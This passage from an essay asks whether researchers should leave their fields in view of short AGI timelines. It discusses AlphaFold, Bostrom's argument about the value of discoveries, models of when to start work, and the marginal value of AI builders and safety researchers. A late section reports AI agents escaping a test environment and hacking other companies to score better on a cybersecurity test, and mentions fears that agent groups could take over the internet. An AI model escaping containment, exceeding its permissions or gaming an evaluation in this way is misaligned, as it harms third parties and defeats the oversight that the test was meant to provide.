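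Research topics changed more than the amount of research. Yu (2026) compared structural biologists with other life scientists and found that the structural biologists published as many papers as before but moved away from their earlier lines of research. Citations to their new projects rose by 10%. According to *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2 came out. Hill and Stein found that research on proteins whose structures had been unknown grew by 16% to 25% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. One of the previously unknown structures was that of Tmem81, a protein that helped biologists studying zebrafish explain how sperm and egg recognise each other.

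A study by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), commissioned by DeepMind, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures. This is limited evidence that AI made them more productive, because the busiest laboratories may have been the quickest to adopt it.

Some of the skills that lost value were in computing. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) estimated that AlphaFold's effect on structural biologists' tendency to work with computer scientists shrank from 2022 to 2024. Easier software and tutorials appeared during that time, so biologists probably needed less help. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) reported that DeepMind has since disbanded the team, and that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Moult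 said the company had achieved what it set out to do, although scientists still struggle to predict how proteins change shape. The people who built AlphaFold therefore had to find new work sooner than most of the researchers whose task it learned to do.

Researchers can take reassurance from AlphaFold only about AI that does one step of their work. A general system might also choose the protein, plan the experiment and interpret the result, leaving biologists fewer other steps to move to.

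### What exposes a field and what protects it

In all three cases, AI could do the task entirely on a computer, it had plenty of data to learn from, and researchers could easily check its answers. Language processing had public benchmarks, and structural biology had a contest in which the organisers compared predictions with unpublished structures. Pure mathematics has similar advantages, especially where software can check a proof.

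Physical work limits how much AI can speed up a research project. If AI reduces the time needed for a fraction s of a project to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. According to the same post, the later version of Hill and Stein's paper estimated that laboratory researchers used to spend 47% of their time determining structures. If AI had done all of that instantly, their projects would have gone only about 1.9 times as fast. If the share had been 90%, they would have gone 10 times as fast. A project with no physical work has no such limit.

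Drug development shows how much work can remain after AI solves one part of a problem. Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold had revealed, although their data are noisy and cover only three years. Hill told Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would have no meaningful effect on its rate. A new drug normally takes 10 to 15 years to develop. The first HIV drug of its type took six, even though regulators were hurrying because of the AIDS epidemic.

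AI could overcome some of this by telling people how to do the physical work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. About four people with AI finished the whole series (5.2%), compared with about five without it (6.6%). The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn beginners into competent experimenters, but it is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It also didn't test what newer models could do for an experienced technician.

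Fields that depend on access to patients, archives or a protected forest are probably the least likely to be overtaken early by AI, though it may still do most of the analysis.

Choosing the question is harder to classify. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), the physicist Andrew Strominger chose a problem for OpenAI's models that physicists had worked hard on without success, but understood well enough to state clearly. Neither he nor his colleague Alex Lupsasca, who works at OpenAI, expected a breakthrough, but an internal model eventually solved the whole problem. Strominger's judgement still mattered, because a vaguer problem might not have produced a result. The need for such judgement protects senior scientists more than their students, many of whom spend their doctorates on a question that somebody else chose. AI may also catch up with people at choosing questions.

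### AI research is exposed too

By these criteria, AI research is among the fields most at risk. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers and can test many ideas by running code, and AI companies have the data and a strong commercial reason to automate it. The main physical limits are the supply of chips and the time large training runs take.

AI companies say this automation has begun. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, while people led the rest. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and no outsider has confirmed the ratings.

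The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. Those interventions and Naam's complaint about flat results on OpenAI's research tasks are reasons not to take the name too literally.

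In at least one independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), AI agents were given the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering. The original authors judged the results and rejected both. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions had much the same result. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. But if the result is typical, AI is taking over the engineering before it can be trusted with the research.

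Short timelines draw newcomers such as the Amsterdam student towards engineering, the part of AI work that the agents did without help. Someone who spends two years learning to write training code may finish when companies need few people to write it.

Topics within AI can also lose importance quickly. Lu and colleagues treated each noun that appeared regularly in paper abstracts as an idea, and tracked when it came into use and when it died out. New ideas appeared at a higher rate after AlexNet and again after the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but the rate later fell both times. The number of ideas in use fell more sharply after the transformer than after AlexNet. Counting nouns is a crude measure, since researchers sometimes just rename things, but the pattern suggests that training for one fashionable method is risky for a newcomer.

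Some kinds of AI work are easier to automate than others. Governance depends on officials' trust and on knowing how institutions work, which AI can't easily replace. Much of safety research is code, which is easier to automate, but its results can be hard to check because tests can miss dangerous behaviour.

Researchers therefore have little reason to move into AI research to escape automation, especially if their current field relies on experiments. But those who think the next few years of AI will matter enormously may still want to work on it, even if the job lasts only that long.

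### Whether demand rises before it falls

Sohl-Dickstein thinks AI will do a growing share of the tasks in many jobs at once, rather than take over one occupation after another. He predicted extremely high demand for people in the top few per cent of any field, because AI would let them do much more, until that demand "drops to almost nothing".

There is some evidence for the rise. Yu found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use AlphaFold2 successfully. Lead authors on protein-structure papers also became more experienced on average. But Hill and Stein mention studies of generative AI in other occupations in which less experienced workers often gained the most. Research may be different because it takes expertise to notice when a plausible answer is wrong, but one case from biology isn't enough to settle this.

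Demand for the best people has not collapsed in any of the three fields, so that half of the prediction rests on reasoning alone. As long as one necessary step still needs a person, speeding up all the others makes that person's time more valuable. Once AI can do that step too, the person's time may be worth very little. If so, rising demand for a group of experts doesn't show that their jobs are safe, because we would also expect demand to rise shortly before a collapse.

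The prediction gives leading scientists a reason to stay in their fields for now. A chemist in the top few per cent of her field could be more valuable there than ever for several years, but would probably be an ordinary beginner in machine learning. A doctoral student gives up less by switching, because the high demand for leading researchers may end before the student becomes one.

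## The value of finding something sooner

Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem in 2027 that a machine would otherwise have proved in 2031. Her work gives the world the theorem four years early. If that is the only value of her work, the third premise is right, and research loses value as the date when machines overtake researchers gets closer. If a discovery also has value beyond the time it saves, short timelines reduce the value of research less.

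### Bostrom's argument

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI that far exceeds human ability, Nick Bostrom argued that the value of a discovery depends on how much sooner it is made than it otherwise would have been. He began with a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows two things about the winner: "that he was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". Bostrom thought the remark harsh but partly true. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quoted the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) and expected it to anger many of his colleagues. He pointed out that Bostrom wasn't calling the medallists' theorems unimportant.

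Bostrom defines a discovery as an act that makes information arrive earlier than it otherwise would. The discovery's value is therefore the value of having the information in the meantime. If others would have solved a problem a year later, the person who solves it first has given the world one year's use of the solution, however much skill it took.

Bostrom then asks what that extra time is worth. It may be worth a great deal if people use the solution in practice at once. It may also be valuable if other theorists can build on the solution, but only if their own work is important and urgent. He suspects that some medallists spent their lives on problems that appealed to them mainly because they were famously difficult.

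The argument so far doesn't depend on AI. Bostrom also expected superintelligent machines, or even moderately enhanced people, to be much better than today's thinkers at answering fundamental questions. He suggested leaving some of the "eternal questions" to these successors. In the meantime, philosophers and mathematicians could work on making sure that humanity has competent successors at all. He thought this would probably produce more philosophy in the end than doing philosophy now.

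Bostrom limits the claim in a footnote. He did not want everyone to leave pure mathematics or philosophy, and he thought it was probably very good that some people can follow their curiosity whether or not it is useful. He was suggesting only that some of the best minds, on realising that their abilities may soon be obsolete, might want to move to theoretical problems where an earlier answer makes a difference, which a mathematician could do without leaving mathematics.

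### How many years a researcher gains

The time gained by finding a result now is how much earlier it becomes available. If other people would have found it c years from now, the gain is c years. If AI overtakes researchers in that field before then, the gain is only the number of years until it does, assuming that AI would produce the result as soon as it could.

Nobody knows the overtaking date, so the best we can do is calculate an average. If we again assume a constant yearly rate, h, the probability that AI hasn't overtaken the researcher after t years is e^(−ht). Adding up this probability over the c years gives

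expected time gained = (1 − e^(−hc))/h.

For a median of m years, h is ln(2)/m, or about 0.693/m. The table gives the expected time gained for three hypothetical results that other people would have found in 2, 10 and 50 years.

| Others would find it in | Median 4 years | Median 12 years | Median 50 years | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 years | 4.8 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 10 |
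| 50 years | 5.8 | 16 | 36 | 50 |

A result that is ten years ahead of its time loses about half its value if the median AGI timeline is four years, but only 7% if the median is 50 years.

Short AGI timelines reduce the value of original work the most, because AGI would probably find the result decades before other researchers would. Without AGI, finding a result 50 years early gains 25 times as many years as finding one two years early. If the median forecast puts AGI four years away, it gains only about three and a half times as many. Work on results that several groups are racing to find loses little, but only because each group was bringing the result forward very little anyway.

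These figures are for a result that someone already has. A student choosing a four-year doctorate has to finish it before gaining anything, so we should multiply each figure by the chance that AI hasn't overtaken the student by then. Suppose others would reach the result ten years after the student. With a four-year median, the expected gain falls from 4.8 years to 2.4, about a quarter of the ten years it would be without AI. With a 12-year median, it falls from 7.6 to 6.0. The student has more reason to worry about short timelines than a professor with nearly finished results.

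Assuming a constant rate also affects the estimate, though less. The ten-year result gains five to six years, instead of 4.8, if we use Kokotajlo's figures for each presidential term and treat the arrival of expert-level AI as the overtaking date.

The formula leaves out what happens to the people who would have found the result later. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, noted in *Superintelligence 29* that these people would instead do other work, which someone else might otherwise have done. A researcher who solves a problem early therefore frees another researcher's time. That can be worth a lot if the other researcher would have spent five years on the problem, but almost nothing if a machine would have solved it in an afternoon, so short timelines reduce this benefit too.

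### A theorem and a treatment

The value of a discovery is the time gained multiplied by what each year is worth. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year and others would have found it ten years later, then without AI, finding it now saves 10,000 lives. With a median AGI timeline of four years, finding it now saves about 4,800, and a later discovery could not save those people. A medical researcher could therefore accept all of Bostrom's claims about the value of discoveries and still have an excellent reason to continue their research.

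A theorem in pure mathematics that nobody has a use for is different. Bostrom allowed that such knowledge might matter for its own sake, and thought the world would be less glorious if nobody studied cosmology or string theory. If it only matters that humanity knows the answer eventually, having it five years sooner adds almost nothing. If a year of knowing the answer is better than a year of not knowing it, the five years do count, though it is hard to say how much. Someone who holds the first view should find Bostrom's argument much more persuasive than someone who holds the second.

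Treatments have the disadvantage of a long payoff time, meaning the years between starting work and its having an effect. A drug discovered today might not reach patients for 12 years. Discovering it sooner still gets it to patients sooner, as long as a drug discovered later would face the same delay. If a machine discovered the drug four years from now and the trials still took 12 years, patients would get it in 16 years, four years later than if someone discovered it today.

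The gain shrinks if AI speeds up the later stages as well. Suppose it cut the whole process after discovery to five years. Patients would then get the drug found by AI after nine years and today's drug after 12, unless the trials of today's drug could speed up too. A commenter on *the costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that AI would remove such delays, citing the Covid vaccine, which took hardly any time to invent but much longer to test in humans, manufacture and distribute. The more medicine in general follows this pattern, the stronger the case for continuing to look for treatments now.

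### Two proofs on the same day

Häggström accepted Bostrom's view of discovery as "wise and balanced", but he found a puzzle in it. His friends Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known mathematical problem, on the same day that Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced another. To make the puzzle clear, Häggström assumed that the teams had worked independently, that a second proof added nothing to the first, and that if neither team had found a proof, one would have taken ten more years. He said that the second assumption was false and the third was pure speculation.

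By Bostrom's measure, Linusson and Wästlund's paper and the other team's paper were each worthless, because if one hadn't been written, the other would still have given the world a proof that day. Yet together they brought the proof forward by ten years. Häggström observed that things are often worth more together than apart, as with a sausage and a bun. But the usual reason is that each thing supplies something the other lacks, and each of these papers contained everything people wanted.

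The puzzle matters less to someone deciding what to work on, because researchers don't know in advance who will succeed. Suppose each team had a 50% chance of finding a proof. One team's attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other fails, which has a 25% chance, so the attempt is worth two and a half expected years to the world. Both attempts together are worth seven and a half, because there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. The separate figures don't add up to the joint one, so Bostrom's measure is a poor way to share out credit afterwards, though it can still help a team choose between this problem and another.

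If both teams had been certain to succeed, one of them should have done something else. Sohl-Dickstein gave similar advice in his talk. He said that when everyone immediately agrees a project is a good idea, about ten other people are probably doing it, and even winning the race to publish is a waste of time. He thought the best projects take a few minutes to explain and get some odd looks at first. This advice needs a limit if timelines are short, because an AI may finish a strange eight-year project before the researcher does, even if nobody else is working on it.

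### Human understanding

Another objection is that discovering things is valuable in itself, so a theorem from a machine is no substitute for one that a person has struggled to prove. Häggström considered this the best objection he could think of, but rejected it. He granted that people may prefer songs and novels by human beings. As a chess player, he finds games between grandmasters much more thrilling than games between computers, even though the computers play better. But very few people, nearly all of them professional mathematicians, can appreciate Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so funding mathematics for this reason would come close to asking taxpayers to pay for mathematicians' enjoyment.

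One commenter replied that theorems are only a by-product, and that the real work is understanding mathematical structures. Häggström agreed that progress in mathematics means more than a longer list of theorems, but asked why that progress had to come from unenhanced humans.

His point about taxpayers is a good argument about public funding, but a weaker one for someone who already has a post and cares about understanding the subject. Once better machines arrived, people could still gain much of that understanding by studying the machines' proofs, though they would lose the experience of being first. Sohl-Dickstein expects to lose it too, and told his audience that he would have to find another source of self-worth. He took some comfort in knowing that most people manage without doing original research.

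A field also has a practical reason to keep training some researchers. As long as AI makes mistakes, somebody has to notice them, and people learn to do that partly by doing research. But this doesn't require every able student to spend ten years on a problem that machines will soon solve.

### Questions and later uses

A commenter called Bo, writing in Swedish, objected to Häggström's post with examples of old mathematics that later became useful. Google originally ranked web pages using the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices from the early twentieth century. Public-key cryptography, which protects internet messages, uses a theorem that Fermat stated in the seventeenth century. Bo conceded that discovering the Perron–Frobenius theorem 50 years later would not have harmed Google, but a 200-year delay would have, and no one in 1910 could have known which delay would matter.

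The example partly supports Bostrom, because a theorem first used 90 years after it was proved would have been just as useful if it had been proved 50 years later. If AI overtakes mathematicians in 2031, a theorem proved in 2027 has practical value only if, by 2031, somebody has used it or built something on it that will be used, which doesn't happen with most pure mathematics.

Bo mainly objected that Bostrom's advice requires researchers to know when a result will be needed. He thought this was clear for an Ebola treatment or a new antibiotic, but not for most research. Häggström answered that researchers have to set priorities under uncertainty anyway. Without some opinion about which problems matter, they couldn't even prefer the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, to counting the primes in an arbitrary interval. Short timelines also make the judgement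 easier, because it is often quite easy to see that nobody will need a theorem within four years, but nearly impossible to predict whether anyone will use it in the next century.

Bo also argued that the important discovery in both his examples was a question, since somebody had to ask how to rank web pages before the theorem could help. AI would therefore have to find interesting new problems rather than prove whatever conjecture people gave it, and in 2014 he doubted that it would do so soon. If he was right about what matters, good questions may gain value as the overtaking date approaches, as long as people remain better than AI at asking them. A machine might take a week to answer a question that would once have taken a generation, so whoever asks it first would see the benefit almost immediately.

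Unfinished work may also help later researchers, including AIs. Vladimir Nesov made this argument about AI safety in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He had in mind subjects such as decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which might take people decades to make practical. He argued that people could give a capable AI even a hopelessly incomplete line of research to develop. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. On this view, researchers should make as much partial progress as they can in the years, or months, before AI takes over the research.

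In a comment on the post, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper was probably better than nothing, but thought short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of about ten. He argued that theory takes time away from work on present-day AI systems or policy, and that a mistaken theory could mislead later AI researchers. He also suspected that people who had spent years on long-term theory would be too ready to believe an argument for continuing it. His factor of ten is a guess, but he is right about other uses of the time, because Nesov showed only that the research keeps some value, and a researcher needs to know whether it is more valuable than the alternatives.

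Nesov's argument is also stronger for safety than for most other subjects, because safety researchers have a special reason not to let an AI decide how to make AI safe. In chemistry, people could let an AI choose a line of research and check whether the compounds work.

### Whether to wait for better machines

If machines will soon do a project much faster, it may seem best not to start it. Writers on space travel have considered the same problem. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", travellers reach Alpha Centauri after a very long voyage and find that people in faster ships got there first. If people always expect a faster ship, they may never launch one. Andrew Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this reluctance to leave an "incentive trap".

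Kennedy showed that there is nevertheless a best time to go. He used the example of a six-light-year journey to Barnard's Star, which would take about 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, he calculated that if the speed ships can reach doubles every century, a crew who waited 690 years could make the trip in 100, arriving 790 years from now. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) gives his best departure as about 635 years from now, with a journey of 145 years. That crew would arrive after 780 years, ten years before the crew who left later. After the best departure date, each extra year of waiting saves less than a year of travel.

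Computing has a version with more practical dates. Chris Gottbrath, Jeremy Bailin and colleagues worked it out in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), a paper that took them two days to write. They assumed that the computing power one can buy for a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that takes N months on today's computer will then finish after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

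if the researcher waits s months, buys a new computer and starts. For any N below about 26 months, which is 18 divided by 0.693, it is best to start immediately. A longer calculation should wait until it would take 26 months. One that takes 41 months today would finish about three months sooner if the researcher spent the first year at the beach.

In *Computational Asteroseismology*, an astronomer applied the rule to his own project and found that his calculations were short enough to start at once. The rule depends on an assumed growth rate, and *Simulations* (2012) warned that Moore's law was an extrapolation that would eventually fail. Kennedy made a similar point about starships. If growth slows, the people who left early may have chosen well.

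Sohl-Dickstein's two-year project, which a machine could later do in three days, is an extreme case of the same problem. For that to happen, research would have to become about 240 times faster in two years, doubling in speed every three months. METR has measured the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubling about that fast, but AI that can do longer tasks doesn't necessarily do them faster. Progress could also come in a jump, when AI first becomes able to do the whole project, but a researcher can't assume that this will happen within those two years.

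Researchers can also switch to better AI halfway through a project, whereas a starship crew is stuck with the engine it left with. Suppose a project would take 36 months with today's tools, in a field where AI doubles the speed of work every year. Someone who starts now and keeps upgrading will finish in about 19 and a half months. Someone who waits a year first will finish after 24 months, having worked for 12 of them. Waiting delays the result by nearly five months and saves about seven months' work.

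Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the researcher would do with the saved time. If the result is a treatment that people urgently need, getting it five months sooner may be worth far more than the labour. If it is a routine analysis, the researcher should probably do something else this year and return to it later. Sohl-Dickstein's example is a strong argument for choosing a different project, but not for doing nothing in the meantime.

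Waiting can also fail if too many people do it. A reader of Centauri Dreams recalled running a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982. Decades later, his $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours, but waiting would have left him without the result until then. He added that waiting for faster hardware worked for him only because he wasn't building it. If all customers had waited for next year's computer, the industry would have had no money to develop one. A historian can postpone a project without delaying AI, but biologists who stopped collecting data might delay the AI systems they were waiting for.

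### Work that keeps its value

Some work has to happen now because the opportunity will disappear. A machine in 2031 can analyse measurements taken in a forest in 2027, but it can't go back and take them. The same is true of interviews with the last speakers of a language, or blood samples from the first months of an epidemic. An ecologist who expects AI to become better than her at analysing data could spend more of the next few years in the field and leave some of the data for a machine to interpret. This is a much smaller change than leaving ecology, and it still makes sense if AI arrives later than she expects.

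Long-running studies also benefit from starting early. If a study of ageing needs 20 years of observations, even very capable AI in 2031 won't be able to shorten that period. Unless AI finds another way to answer the question, starting the study four years earlier gives the answer four years earlier, even if AI does all the analysis.

Methods and standards can become more useful as AI improves. Sohl-Dickstein advised researchers to develop methods that work better with more computing power, and to pose questions or establish practices that later research will adopt. He contrasted email with chat. Anyone can email anyone because two scientists proposed a common standard around 1980. Nobody proposed one for chat until about a decade later, and people still can't send messages freely between services. A machine could easily design a better standard in 2035, but it might not be able to persuade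 everyone to switch. Few proposed standards succeed, however, so a new framework is unlikely to be as valuable as the email standard.

Short projects with an immediate use are safer. If a hospital can use a result within six months, there is little time for AI to overtake the project, and patients benefit even if AI could have found the same thing two years later.

Finally, some problems have a deadline. If a company is going to train a dangerous AI system in 2029, a method for controlling it is worth far more in 2028 than in 2030, and nobody can safely leave the problem for that system to solve. Some philosophical problems have the same deadline. One member of Grace's reading group disagreed with Bostrom about postponing philosophy, because the hardest questions in *Superintelligence* are about what people should value. Bostrom agreed that some philosophical problems are relevant to the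 risks from AI and wanted people to work on those first. A philosopher who accepts his argument therefore has to ask whether anyone building AI will need the answer to a problem before a machine can supply it.

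## What one more researcher adds to AI

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, started out as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved to AI in 2014 because he believed it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. Many people give the same reason for building AI. A biologist can speed up only a small part of biology, whereas someone who speeds up AI also speeds up every science that uses it.

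This argument supports the fourth premise only if one more researcher speeds up AGI's arrival enough to matter and it is good for AGI to arrive sooner. Many people who work on safety or governance doubt that sooner is better, so the value of their work needs a separate estimate.

### How much sooner AGI would arrive

Suppose 10,000 people are building AGI and will finish in ten years. One more person makes the group 0.01% larger but probably speeds up progress by less than that, because people in a large group duplicate each other's work and compete for the same equipment. A simple assumption is that the rate of progress grows with the square root of the workforce, so a group four times as large makes progress twice as fast.

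If N people would finish in T years, one addition multiplies their speed by √(1 + 1/N), which is about 1 + 1/(2N). AGI then arrives sooner by about

T/(2N).

Ten years is 87,660 hours, so one more person among 10,000 brings AGI forward by 4.4 hours, in return for a decade of work.

Those few hours matter because the whole world would get AGI sooner. About 60 million people die each year, or nearly 7,000 an hour. If AGI eventually prevented one death in ten, having it 4.4 hours earlier would save about 3,000 lives. By comparison, suppose a medical researcher finds a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, and finds it ten years before anyone else would have. If the median AGI timeline is four years, the earlier discovery would save about 4,800 people. Most medical researchers never find such a treatment, but a competent AI engineer could expect to contribute roughly an average share.

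One death in ten is only an illustration, and Amodei hopes for much more. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Short timelines weaken this argument for building AGI, because one more person has less time in which to hasten it. If AGI is four years away, one more person among 10,000 brings it forward by an hour and three-quarters, or by less than an hour if they spend the first two years retraining.

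### How many people are building it

Nobody publishes a count of the people who build frontier AI (the most capable systems), but some companies' staff numbers are available. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had 4,500 earlier that year and planned to have 8,000 by year-end, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, which cites the Financial Times.

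Many of these people sell AI rather than build it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. These figures cover vacancies, so the share among existing staff may be lower. Google and Meta also build frontier models, but Epoch AI warns that their staff counts aren't directly comparable because they leave out some people who support AI work. University researchers contribute ideas too. A total of 10,000 is reasonable, but the true figure could easily be a third of that or three times as much.

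| People building AGI | Time gained if AGI is 4 years away | Time gained if AGI is 10 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.8 hours | 15 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.8 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 30,000 | 35 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 10 million | 6 seconds | 16 seconds |

The last row represents AI doing AI research. Benjamin Todd told Qureshi (2026) in a May interview that once AI can do this, each company could have the equivalent of about 10 million researchers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki expect such research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years", according to Gizmodo. If they are right, a newcomer has only those few years to make much difference to the speed of AI progress.

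Amodei moved when the field was much smaller. If 1,000 people had been working towards AGI in 2014 and it was ten years away, one more person would have made it arrive nearly two days sooner. That is ten times the effect of adding one person to 10,000. His decision may have been right then and still not be a good model for a biologist today.

### Who would have done the work anyway

The calculation also assumes that the newcomer makes the workforce larger. If a company has a fixed number of posts, hiring one applicant means turning down another. If the person it hires is 10% more productive than the one it turns down, the company gains a tenth of a worker's output, and the 4.4 hours shrink to 26 minutes.

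But companies that grow as fast as OpenAI may hire nearly everyone who is good enough, in which case a newcomer adds to the number of researchers instead of displacing someone. Even if the number of posts is fixed, the rejected applicant may join another AI company, so the industry still gains someone. Replaceability therefore reduces a person's effect on one employer more than their effect on the speed of the whole field.

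Pay gives a rough idea of how much companies want more staff. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant* (Hale, 2026), a TechRadar article, puts the cost at more than $100,000 a month per employee, which fits the company's accounts. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Divided among the 5,300 employees it had in September, that is about $99,000 a month each. The actual average was presumably higher, because the company had fewer employees in the spring.

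AI companies wouldn't pay people so much if they could easily do without them. But their pay reflects their value to the company, which includes the customers they win from its rivals. If an engineer helps Anthropic take a contract from OpenAI, Anthropic earns more, though AGI may arrive no sooner. High pay is therefore better evidence that a person will be well rewarded for moving than that the move will speed up science.

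### Whether people or chips limit progress

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an extra researcher doesn't bring any. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of over a million at the end of 2025. If every chip is already in use, a new researcher's experiments have to replace someone else's.

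The calculation can account for this with a smaller exponent. With the square root, an exponent of 0.5, doubling the workforce makes progress about 41% faster. If chips are the main limit, doubling it might make progress only 7% faster, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.1. One more person among 10,000 would then bring a date ten years away forward by 53 minutes.

AI companies are buying chips quickly, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. If the supply of chips grows faster than the supply of good researchers, a shortage of researchers will limit progress more. Researchers also find ways to get the same results from fewer chips, and 80,000 Hours says that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Someone good at this is especially useful when chips are scarce, though the work also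 requires experiments, which use chips.

### The exceptional contributor

Individual researchers' contributions can differ greatly from the average. Someone who made the entire field 1% faster for ten years would bring AGI forward by about five weeks, 200 times as much as the typical newcomer in the calculation. Most of the benefit of recruiting people into AI might come from a very small number of them.

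It is hard to know in advance which researchers will add the most to AI. A record of important discoveries in physics is some evidence, but part of a physicist's success comes from knowing physics, and she could lose that advantage by switching fields. Bostrom measures a discovery's value by how much sooner it becomes available. If she invented a better kind of neural network six months before somebody else would have, she would add only six months' use of it. In a crowded and well-funded field, somebody else would often make the same discovery soon afterward. A brilliant scientist may bring discoveries forward by much more in a subject where few people are working on the same problem.

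### When haste does harm

All of this assumes that reaching AGI sooner is good. Many people building it are no longer confident of that. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this led Altman to pause some of OpenAI's training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

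A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

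In September, Amodei went further. He wanted companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly, because AI had begun to help build its successors and because a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. With today's models, he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

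Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the deaths caused by a year's delay. If AGI would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay means about six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive now, a year's delay would save more lives than it loses if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300. Even if AGI prevented every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower it further. Anyone who accepts Amodei's claim about an extra year or two should therefore regard ordinary capabilities research as harmful on balance, unless it also makes AI safer or stops a worse developer from building AGI first.

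Delay could also increase other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that very capable AI could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases, so delay reduces the total risk only if AI is dangerous compared with all those threats together. AI could also become riskier during the delay if a war broke out or if computing power built up for later systems to exploit. If one careful company stops and a reckless one continues, AGI might arrive almost as soon and be more dangerous.

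Amodei relies on this last point to defend Anthropic's work. He considers a complete halt impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. But this argument is about who builds AGI and how, so it gives little support to someone who wants to move into AI simply to make cures arrive sooner, which was Amodei's reason for leaving biology.

### The size of the safety field

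Far fewer people work on reducing the risks. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand do so full time, compared with millions working on problems such as climate change or international development. The estimate is at least a year old, and it is unclear whom it includes, since a security engineer at an AI company might count as working on safety or on building AI.

How much one more person adds depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that when a problem's difficulty is unknown, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work. Every doubling of the work then adds the same amount to that chance, so the thousandth researcher adds ten times as much as the ten-thousandth.

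Suppose 3,000 people work on safety, and doubling their number would cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point. One more person would provide about one two-thousandth of that benefit, reducing the risk by roughly five in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save about 38,000 lives on average, more than ten times the builder's 3,000.

That comparison depends almost entirely on the one-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is an assumption. If doubling the field reduced the risk by only 0.08 points, an extra safety researcher and an extra builder would save about the same number of lives. Anyone who thinks AI cannot cause a catastrophe, or that safety research cannot prevent one, should put the reduction near zero.

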